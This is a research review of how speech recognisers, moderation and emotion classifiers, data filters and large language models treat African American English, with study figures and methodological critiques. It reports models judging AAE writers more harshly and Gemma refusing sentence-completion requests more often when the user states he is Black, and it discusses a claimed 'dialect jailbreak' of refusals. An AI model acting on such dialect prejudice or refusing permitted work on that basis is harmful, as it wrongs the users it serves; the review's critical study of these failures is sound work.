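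Training at a larger scale can also help. Chang and colleagues report that Google's Universal Speech Model, trained on 12 million hours of YouTube audio and then on transcribed speech, reached a WER of 11.2% on CORAAL. This is far below the 35% reported in 2020, though the two tests may have used different parts of the corpus. The result shows that recognisers can do much better on AAE, but without a matched MAE score it does not show that the gap has closed.

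Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of recordings, takes fewer resources. *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings* (2026) applied it to Whisper with recordings of Southern speech. The WER on similar recordings fell by an average of 37%, and accuracy on CORAAL also improved. The original Whisper models were generally better on a collection of mostly read speech, so a developer who fine-tunes a model for one kind of speech has to keep testing it on other kinds. Akomoize and colleagues also report that WER falls as they fine-tune models on AAE, but their work is unfinished and they give no figures.

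The largest new collection comes from Project Elevate Black Voices, a partnership between Howard University, which is historically Black, and Google, which funds the project. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports that more than 530 African Americans in 32 states took part. They answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" over three weeks and received up to $599 each. A Black-owned company transcribed the resulting 600 hours of speech. Google plans to use the collection to improve its products, but accounts of the project don't give error rates from before and after its use.

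Howard keeps full ownership and licensing rights to the recordings, according to Unheard Voices Magazine (2025), and planned to release the first version only to researchers and institutions affiliated with historically Black colleges and universities. Washingtonian adds that Google also has access and that the colleges must apply for specific projects. These limits are meant to prevent uses that would invade the participants' privacy or otherwise harm them. Privacy is a concern because a voice can identify a person even after names are removed.

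The restrictions make auditing harder. Anyone can download CORAAL and test a recogniser on it, but most outsiders can't use the Howard recordings to check whether Google's products have improved, and Google's competitors can't train on them. Howard could help without releasing any audio. It could set aside some speakers' recordings that no company may train on, test commercial systems on those recordings each year, and publish the WER along with the percentage of each grammatical feature's uses that the transcripts preserve.

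## Testing text classifiers and data filters

Moderation software flags abusive posts, emotion classifiers label posts as angry or joyful, and filters select web pages for a language model's training data. Researchers have tested all three and found more errors, or lower scores, for text associated with African Americans. But most of these tests identify AAE from the words in a text and the neighbourhoods where people use those words. They don't check the text's grammar, so they provide limited evidence about what causes these differences.

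### How most studies find AAE text

A test for bias needs thousands of AAE texts, but few collections have dialect labels, so most researchers use a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. Blodgett's team began with public tweets from 2013 that included a location. They excluded retweets, tweets with links and authors with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million people. For each tweet, they looked up the census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents, and recorded the percentages of residents who were Black, white, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these percentages over each author's tweets.

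The model learns four lists of word probabilities, called topics, one for each group. It assumes that every word in a tweet comes from one of the topics, and that the mix of topics tends to resemble the author's census percentages. Words used mostly in Black neighbourhoods therefore become likely in the African American topic. "Talmbout" ("talking about"), for example, is about 810 times as likely in that topic as in the others. A tweet's score is the share of its words that the model assigns to the African American topic. Researchers often count a tweet as AAE if its score is above 0.8.

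An author's location has a strong effect on the score. If a word is equally common in all four topics, the model estimates the probability that it belongs to the African American topic as:

(other words assigned to the topic + 10 × census share) / (other words in the tweet + 10)

Blodgett and colleagues chose the value of 10. The tweets they sampled averaged 9.4 words, so the neighbourhood typically counts for slightly more than the rest of the tweet. Suppose someone who tweets from areas that are 90% Black writes "see you at lunch", and all four words are equally common in every topic. The tweet would score about 0.9 and count as AAE.

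In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) acknowledge that a high score can come from either the neighbourhood or the words. They hesitate to call the resulting collection "AAE" and prefer "AA-aligned". When researchers apply the model to text without a location, the score depends only on the words.

The model also ignores word order, so it can't detect a zero copula or distinguish habitual "be" from other uses of "be". Pattern searches by Blodgett and colleagues showed that high-scoring tweets contain more AAE grammar on average, but the three constructions they checked were most common at scores of 0.7 to 0.8 and less common above that. The highest-scoring tweets tend to be shorter, which may explain the drop.

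A high score can therefore reflect an author's neighbourhood, slang, spelling or choice of subject. The problem is worse on web pages, which the model was not built for. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of AAE to check texts that the model had found in C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models. The annotators saw AAE features in 44.7% of texts with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of texts with scores of 0.9 or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

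### Toxicity and hate speech classifiers

Developers train toxicity classifiers on posts that paid annotators have labelled as, for example, "offensive" or "hate speech". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used sets of labelled tweets. In both, tweets with higher AAE scores were more likely to be labelled as harmful. AAE scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets not used in training.

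| Result on test tweets | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset: wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First dataset: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second dataset: wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second dataset: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE even though it wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets. Annotators had labelled 77% of that dataset offensive, and the correlation implies an even higher share among the AAE tweets, so a classifier could match most of their labels by marking every tweet offensive. An audit that compared only accuracy would not have revealed the high rate of false positives.

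The 46.3% comes from a dataset collected by searching for terms from a hate speech database, so it is not a rate for ordinary tweets. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifier on two broader collections. In the first, it gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In the second, where users had reported their own race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users.

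The survey result is useful because it doesn't depend on the demographic model. Its gap is smaller, probably because many African Americans write few tweets in AAE. Nobody had labelled these tweets for offensiveness, so the comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found bias against AAE tweets in classifiers trained on each of five datasets, so the problem was not confined to one team's annotators.

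In *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Lwowski, Rad and Rios (2022) labelled about 14,000 tweets posted from 15 US cities early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The classifiers' false positive rate was 15.4% for AAE tweets and 9.2% for tweets in mainstream English. City averages ranged from 9.3% in Miami to 16.7% in Phoenix, but had almost no correlation (0.10) with the Black share of a city's population.

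These two findings are compatible. If the AAE share of tweets were 30 percentage points higher in one city than in another, the 6.2-point gap in false positive rates would raise the first city's overall rate by only about 1.9 points. With 15 cities, other differences could easily hide an effect of that size. For instance, the tweets differed in topic, and the classifiers had trouble with pandemic phrases such as "Wuhan virus". The classifiers also missed anti-immigrant posts in cities near the Mexican border and respelled swear words in New Orleans, Philadelphia and Memphis. Comparing city averages is therefore a poor way to look for dialect bias.

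### Grammar, vocabulary or annotators' labels

Swear words and reclaimed slurs account for many of the flags. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective, a toxicity tool from Alphabet's Jigsaw, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him".

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained two classifiers on the datasets that Sap and colleagues had used. To measure the effect of swear words, they replaced those in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

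| Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first dataset) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (first dataset) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (second dataset) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech (second dataset) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Harris and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of roughly 20 to 30%, but the figures are percentage points and apply only to tweets that contained swear words. Adding the two harmful labels for each classifier gives larger drops, from 98.6% to 66.0% for the first and from 95.7% to 56.5% for the second. These drops are larger partly because the second classifier moved some tweets from "hate speech" to the milder "abusive".

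The test has two weaknesses. When the researchers checked 50 reworded tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Leftover swear words would make the measured effect too small. The rewording also replaced the n-word with words such as "man", which removed some dialect vocabulary along with the profanity. The results therefore show that individual words matter a great deal, but don't separate the effect of swearing from that of AAE vocabulary in general.

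Harris and colleagues found no sign that grammar affected whether tweets were labelled offensive. They searched 50,000 AAE tweets for phrases in four grammatical categories. The first classifier labelled 28.5% of all the tweets offensive, and between 25.4% and 28.7% of the tweets in each category. The lowest figure, for the category that includes negative concord, comes from only 138 tweets, so its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 33%.

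This is weak evidence that grammar has no effect. The comparison is between AAE tweets that contain a listed phrase and AAE tweets in general, many of which have AAE grammar that the list misses. The list has no entry for zero copula, for example, and it includes "gonna" and "wanna", which occur in all informal English. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing AAE sentences directly with MAE equivalents.

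The city study weakly suggests that swearing is not the whole cause. Lwowski and colleagues counted any tweet with profanity as offensive. If their annotators applied that rule consistently, the false positive rates were calculated only from tweets without swear words, yet the classifiers wrongly flagged more of the AAE ones. Spelling, other vocabulary or grammar could explain the difference.

Classifiers learn which words to penalise from their training labels, and annotators' labels depend on what they know about the author. Sap and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another was also told its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. These are the results for the AAE tweets:

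| Information given | Could offend someone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The effect is substantial for such a simple change, though the workers, about three quarters of whom were white, may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

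Vocabulary and labels are parts of the same explanation, because annotators who don't know how a word is used in AAE label it as offensive, and the classifier learns to flag it wherever it appears. There is good evidence for this, but the separate effect of grammar remains largely unmeasured. A tester could isolate it with four versions of a sentence: "he is always working", "he be working", "his ass is always working" and "his ass be working". Comparing the first two shows the effect of grammar, and comparing the first and third shows the effect of the word. The fourth shows whether grammar and the word together have a larger effect than their separate effects would predict.

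### Moderation systems in 2026

Perspective's owners have deprecated it, and platforms are turning to large language models that apply a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether these systems can recognise reclaimed slurs. They used 100 posts for each of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. They tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard.

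The systems' agreement with the annotators was low, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts (0 is the level expected by chance). For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and almost every hostile one, so it barely distinguished between them. However, it was built to check requests to chatbots and may not be suited to social media posts.

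Some of the disagreement probably arises because the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the community, information that a moderation system usually doesn't have. Without that assumption, "reclaimed" might be an unsafe guess even where the annotators were right to choose it.

When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.06 for hostile posts, as well as 0.13 for reclaimed ones, so the new policy would also let more real abuse through. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not be adjusted this way.

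The study covers slurs, not AAE grammar, so it can't show how these systems treat sentences like "he be working". The general-purpose models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also much older than the strongest models of late 2026. The study does show that replacing Perspective with a language model doesn't by itself solve the problem with reclaimed words.

### Emotion classifiers

Companies and researchers use emotion classifiers to study product reviews, public opinion and mental health. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested several of these classifiers on tweets posted from Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They scored each tweet's dialect density by averaging automatic measures of AAE features, then selected 875 tweets, about half of them with high density. Three African American annotators who spoke AAE supplied the reference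 labels for the high-density tweets. All 12 annotators, including nine who did not speak AAE, labeled the low-density tweets.

Among tweets that weren't angry, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of low-density tweets and 60% of high-density ones. The researchers counted an emotion as present whenever its score was at least 0.05, a low threshold that probably raised both figures. The threshold alone doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which answers directly instead of giving scores, wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in high-density tweets as in low-density ones and missed joy four times as often.

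Using different annotators for the two groups of tweets could have introduced error, but it probably didn't create the gap. The AAE speakers generally saw more anger than the other annotators, so their labels would reduce false positives in the high-density tweets and make the gap smaller.

Vocabulary is again a likely cause. Two of the features in the density score are the n-word and constructions with "ass", so high-density tweets contain more words that classifiers associate with anger. In a regression on individual features, these two had the strongest average association with the models' emotion labels (0.20 and 0.24). Subject-verb agreement, which covers the absent third-person -s, averaged 0.19. This is some of the only evidence that grammar might matter. But the averages include only statistically significant results, and tweets with an absent -s may differ from others in ways the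 regression didn't measure.

To see whether more inclusive training data would help, Dorn and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Latimer, a version fine-tuned on material such as oral histories, folk tales and community publications. The table gives each error rate on high-density tweets divided by the rate on low-density tweets, so a value of 1 means no gap.

| Error | GPT-4o-mini | Latimer |
|---|---|---|
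| Anger wrongly detected | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Disgust wrongly detected | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Joy missed | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Dorn and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning of this kind makes a model fairer, but the improvement is small and they give no confidence intervals for it. For disgust, fine-tuning may not have helped AAE speakers. Latimer's average rate of false disgust was slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini's (0.16 versus 0.15). Together with the ratios, this suggests that its errors on high-density tweets hardly changed while its errors on low-density tweets increased. Latimer's average F1 was also slightly lower (0.56 versus 0.59). The researchers didn't fine-tune SpanEmo, so the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning would reduce its gap of 25% to 60%.

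Such errors can distort maps of public mood. Across Los Angeles neighbourhoods, the models' predictions of anger had a median correlation of 0.27 with the African American share of the population. Some of this correlation could reflect real differences in what people wrote about, but a researcher who accepted the map without question would count the classifiers' mistakes as anger.

### Text that software rejects as not English

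Before classifying a collection of posts, engineers often discard everything that isn't in English. Blodgett and O'Connor tested four language identification programs on 20,000 tweets. One of them, langid.py, was more than 99.9% confident that a tweet beginning "he woke af smart af educated af" was Danish. Nearly all the tweets were in English, so the share each program identified as English is a good measure of its accuracy.

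| Program | AA-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | AA-aligned, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

Three of the four programs had their largest gaps on the shortest tweets. These tweets made up 41.7% of the AA-aligned messages in the whole collection. Blodgett and O'Connor calculate that an analyst who kept only the short tweets that Twitter labelled English would undercount African American opinions by 27% relative to white ones.

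Spelling is a more likely cause than grammar, because language identification programs usually rely on short sequences of letters. Writing "den" for "then" changes those sequences, while leaving out "is" removes only two letters. In their earlier study, Blodgett and colleagues largely fixed the problem by accepting a rejected message as English if their demographic model found enough words from its African American, white and Hispanic topics. Among 2014 tweets with high African American scores, this raised the share recognised as English from 80.1% with langid.py alone to 99.5%.

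The programs in the table date from 2013 to 2017, so their error rates don't describe current software. The pattern by length is still useful for testing, because an engineer who checks a language filter only on full articles could miss errors in comments and chat messages.

### Filters for training data

Language model developers start with billions of web pages and filter out those that seem to be in the wrong language, toxic or poorly written. Deas and colleagues used the demographic model to estimate how much AAE remained in 12 public collections. The shares ranged from 0.007% of documents in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. FineWeb-Edu, a baseline that keeps only educational pages, had 0.0009%. Companies don't publish the data behind most commercial models, so the share of AAE in that data is unknown.

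These percentages are rough. Weighting the annotators' results by the number of documents in each score range suggests that only about 42% of the C4 documents with scores of 0.5 or more contained AAE features, so the true share could be well below the reported one. It could also be higher if the model missed many documents, such as MAE articles with a few quotations in AAE. The African American share of the US population is not a good target for these percentages, since many African Americans don't speak AAE and people of all backgrounds write formal web pages in MAE.

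The clearest evidence that filtering removes AAE comes from comparing two versions of C4, one with and one without the pages that contain a word on a block list of mostly offensive terms. Filtering with the list removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those classified as AAE (from 447,032 to 280,604). The demographic model's mistakes affect both versions, so they matter less for this comparison than for the estimate of AAE's total share.

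Deas and colleagues also ran the classifier by Masis and colleagues on the text before and after block-list filtering, and found that every grammatical feature became less frequent. Zero copula was the most common feature before filtering but not afterwards. A list of forbidden words can therefore reduce a model's exposure to a grammatical construction, because the words and the construction occur on the same pages.

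Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on documents from RedPajama-v2 with high African American or high white scores, and 13 gave lower average ratings to the African American group. This is limited evidence of bias against AAE because the researchers selected documents with scores of at least 0.8, and annotators had found AAE features in less than a third of C4 texts in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents were something else, such as lists of musicians, which a filter might reasonably reject. Average ratings also don't show how many documents each filter would remove.

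A second test used texts from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep CORAAL interviews than AAE tweets or hip-hop lyrics, although the interviews contain plenty of AAE grammar. This suggests that the filters respond more to profanity, spelling and style than to grammar. A comparison with interviews in MAE would test that directly, but Deas and colleagues didn't include one.

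Relaxing the filters would not necessarily give models better examples of AAE. Nearly 15% of the AAE documents in the unfiltered version of C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. In the filtered version, the annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-generated, and others were company posts imitating AAE. The annotators also judged 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a model to produce, though their agreement on that question was little better than chance.

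Everyday conversation is scarce on the web, so developers who want a model to learn AAE would have to add AAE conversations deliberately, with the speakers' consent. They could then run their filters on those conversations and on comparable MAE ones, and check what share of each passes.

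## Testing how large language models judge and answer speakers

Employers, researchers and customer-service departments use large language models to assess people from a few lines of their writing. Studies from 2024 to 2026 found that these models can assess someone who writes in AAE more harshly than someone who writes the same thing in MAE, and can give AAE writers worse answers to the same question. The gap in assessments varies greatly with how researchers question the models, though, and informal spelling may account for part of it.

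### One message in two guises

A matched-guise test presents the same content in two language varieties and compares the judgments each receives. Sociolinguists developed it by asking listeners to rate the traits of speakers recorded in two languages or dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

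One of their AAE texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and gives the reason as "cus they be feelin too real". The MAE version has "I am" for "I be", and its reason is "because they feel too real". The test works like this:

1. Put the AAE text into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be".
2. Record the probability the model gives to a particular next word, such as "lazy".
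3. Do the same with the MAE text.
4. Divide the AAE probability by the MAE probability and take the logarithm.
5. Repeat with many pairs of texts and several wordings of the prompt, then average the results.

As a formula:

association with AAE = average of ln(P(word | AAE text) / P(word | MAE text))

Suppose the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the AAE text and 0.002 after the MAE text. The ratio is 2, and the score is its natural logarithm, 0.69. If dialect made no difference, the ratio would be 1 and the score 0. A high score doesn't mean that the model would normally call the writer lazy, because "lazy" could be an unlikely next word after both texts.

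The prompts never mention race. Hofmann and colleagues tested models on 2,019 AAE tweets paired with MAE translations, and also on unrelated AAE and MAE tweets. The unrelated tweets are closer to real use, since two job applicants would write about different things, but a difference in judgments could then come from the topic. The translated pairs better isolate the effect of the wording.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

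Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took trait adjectives from a series of studies that began in 1933, in which Americans chose the five words from a list that best described a given ethnic group. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The people in those studies had also chosen some positive words, such as "musical" and "loyal", but the models' strongest associations were all negative.

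Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The comparison is loose because the models described the writers of particular texts, while the people described a named group and did not see the tweets.

The models gave much more favourable answers when the researchers asked them directly about African Americans. The top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive for African Americans, such as "brilliant", but all negative for writers of AAE.

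Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings of replies guide the model, may explain part of this gap. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans was 0.22 in GPT-3, which did not have this training, and 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. For AAE texts, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues write that models with this training showed stronger prejudice against the dialect, but their test of that was not significant (p = 0.3). Larger models showed stronger dialect prejudice than smaller ones, even though they predicted AAE text better.

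The researchers then asked the models to match writers to jobs. On average, the models associated the 84 occupations less with AAE than with MAE. The jobs they associated least with AAE included professor, psychologist and economist, and those they associated most with it included cook, guard, singer and comedian. In a separate analysis of 65 occupations, association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

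For criminal verdicts, the models had to decide hypothetical trials in which the defendant's text was the only evidence.

| Decision | AAE text | MAE text |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Courts don't decide cases on the basis of a tweet, so the rates themselves mean little. The differences between them show that dialect can change a model's forced choice when it has no other information, but not how large the effect would be in a case file with real evidence.

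### Comparisons, names and labels in newer models

The 2024 study didn't ask models to make comparisons, as a recruiter does when asking one to rank applicants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, sometimes alone and sometimes next to its translation.

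The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, here the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When the models rated each tweet alone, MAE tweets scored higher for "articulation", with a d of about 0.59 to 0.69, a moderate effect. The effect for "determination" was below 0.2. Showing the two versions together raised DeepSeek-V3's average d by 52%, and the gap also grew on most traits for the other two models. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase.

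Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side ratings, this widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. They present this as contradicting the 2024 study, in which models responded more favorably when the prompt named the group. But both findings can be true, because the 2024 prompts asked about African Americans in general, without any AAE text, while theirs labeled the dialect of a tweet the model was already rating.

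*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) draws a sharper contrast between naming a group and using its dialect. Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short self-introductions. One experiment changed only the writer's first name, and another changed the dialect. The table shows the change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

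| Question | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 | −77.4 |

All 19 models rated writers of AAE as less hireable than writers of MAE, and 16 rated them as less intelligent. Llama 4 Maverick judged that the writer had been in prison for 22% of the AAE introductions and none of the MAE ones. An employer who tested a system only by swapping names would not detect these differences.

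However, the dialect figures in the table come from only 15 pairs of introductions, too few to be typical of AAE. Törnberg also sent the models texts in batches of ten that mixed the two varieties. This let the models compare the varieties, which may have widened the gap, as it did for Kondapally and colleagues.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports much smaller effects. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models from Western, Middle Eastern and East Asian developers on 260 sentences, using adjectives relevant to housing, such as "reliable" and "shady". AAE raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17% on average (d = 0.18). The increase was about 3% when the model was assessing a tenant, but more than 20% for a neighbour or roommate. All ten models showed an increase for roommates, and nine showed one for neighbours.

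As a baseline, Abdullah and Orji replaced the sentences with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Dialect had only modestly larger effects than these facts, so much of the measured effect could be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Both "dirty" and "clean" also became more likely for AAE roommates. "Dirty" rose more, but a clear stereotype would have made "clean" less likely.

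They also report a correlation of 0.92 between how unpredictable each variety was to the models and how strongly the models associated it with negative adjectives. The correlation is calculated from only four averages, one each for MAE, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to nearly 1. It is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes the bias.

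One study seems to show the opposite. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and others gave the instruction in AAE. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. The other model, Qwen 3, never refused. Gemma's refusals nearly disappeared when the instruction was in AAE, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

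Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation. Nearly all the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and each condition had 2,219 prompts:

| Prompt | Evasions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, user says he is Black | 630 | 28.4% |
| AAE, no stated identity | 116 | 5.2% |
| MAE, no stated identity | 95 | 4.3% |

Leaving out the identity removed most of the refusals, and the AAE condition had slightly more refusals than plain MAE. The AAE condition was a single instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The instruction has slang and respelled words but no zero copula, habitual "be" or negative concord.

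### Dialect, tone and meaning

Matched texts often differ in more than dialect. In the pair about bad dreams, "be" is AAE grammar, but people of any background might type "cus" or "feelin". Törnberg's rules for making AAE text included "-in'" for "-ing" and "real" as an intensifier, both common in informal English generally. Judging whether a text sounds professional is close to judging whether it is formal, so a large gap there is hard to interpret without an informal MAE version for comparison. The answers about hiring and intelligence are more troubling, since neither informality nor dialect is good evidence of a person's intelligence or suitability for a job.

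The housing study also suggests that formality affects how models judge speakers. Models associated negative adjectives less with Nigerian Standard English than with MAE. Abdullah and Orji describe their Nigerian Standard English as formal and close to the standard, while the MAE sentences were translations of tweets.

Informality is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hofmann and colleagues found negative associations for each of eight AAE features, including zero copula, habitual "be" and the absent third-person -s. The associations were stronger in texts with more of these features. They also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and report that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard text could account for the results. A direct test would separate spelling from grammar by adding two versions of the example, "cus they feel too real" and "because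 they be feeling too real".

Translation can also change what a text means. To check for this, Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used a program to score how similar AAE tweets were in meaning to their MAE translations. The pairs averaged 0.92, far above the 0.41 for unrelated texts. But MAE text scored 0.96 against a copy with 5% of its characters replaced at random, so the measure is probably too coarse to detect a change in tone from angry to mildly annoyed.

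*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested whether models judge a tweet's sentiment differently when it is translated from African American English (AAE) into Mainstream American English (MAE). The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 AAE tweets into MAE and then back into AAE, and asked six open models to label each version as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of tweets got a different label in MAE than in the original AAE. To exclude tweets whose meaning might have changed in translation, the researchers then took a set that native speakers had judged natural and kept only the tweets with the same label in both AAE versions. Of these, 13% to 48% still got a different label in MAE.

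The check could miss a change in tone, because a translator could soften an angry tweet in MAE and make it angry again when translating it back. For 91.3% of the tweets in a sample, the three native speakers who reviewed them agreed on whether the meaning had survived. This is not the percentage of translations that were accurate.

### Understanding questions in AAE

A model can misunderstand users without stereotyping them. In 2023, Deas and colleagues tested for such misunderstandings by having models rewrite AAE texts in MAE and MAE texts in AAE. According to a summary by De Timmerman and colleagues, the models routinely failed to preserve the meaning and tone of the AAE. Those models are now several generations old.

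Yang measured comprehension in newer models with a revised version of the reasoning questions that Lin and colleagues had paid AAE speakers to rewrite. All eight models scored lower on the AAE versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. These are the results for five of them when they reasoned step by step:

| Model | MAE questions | AAE questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
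| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |

GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0% on the AAE questions, about a third more mistakes. In Yang's tests, random spelling errors and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average, compared with 3.1 for AAE. The AAE questions also contain rephrasing and conversational fillers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of grammar alone.

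Yang then tested whether the gap comes from how language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. AAE text needs slightly more tokens, so if that were the problem, feeding the models single characters should have closed the gap. The gap narrowed for four of nine models and widened for the other five, so token splitting is probably not the main cause.

Another experiment compared how different texts would change a model during training. An AAE question and its MAE version produced less similar changes than two unrelated MAE questions. Yang takes this as a sign that models learn unequally from the two varieties. However, this kind of training teaches a model to predict wording, so two MAE questions might produce similar changes because their styles are similar. The more useful result is that AAE was harder for all nine models to predict, which fits its scarcity in training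 data.

### Reward models

After the first stage of training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, to steer a language model towards replies that people prefer. A reward model that gives AAE lower scores can push the language model towards MAE. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models score AAE replies lower and favour MAE even when the prompt is in AAE. Haq and Saldías cite the same study as finding that accuracy was 4% lower on AAE on average.

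Yang's results are less uniform. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer after an AAE question and after its MAE version. Eight gave significantly different scores, but which version scored higher depended on the subject. On average, scores were higher after the MAE version for programming questions and after the AAE version for logic and planning. All the effects were small (d of 0.25 or less).

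Unlike Mire and colleagues, Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. In training, a reward model usually compares several replies to one question, so a preference for one dialect in the question would affect all the replies' scores alike and largely cancel out, while a preference for MAE replies would not. Yang's mixed results are therefore weak evidence against the finding by Mire and colleagues, which concerns the part of training that shapes how a model writes.

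### The variety models write in

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also tested how its six models ranked possible continuations of a tweet. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five ranked "I'm going to stay in my room" above "Imma stay in my room". MAE continuations were more predictable on average for all six models, even after an AAE opening.

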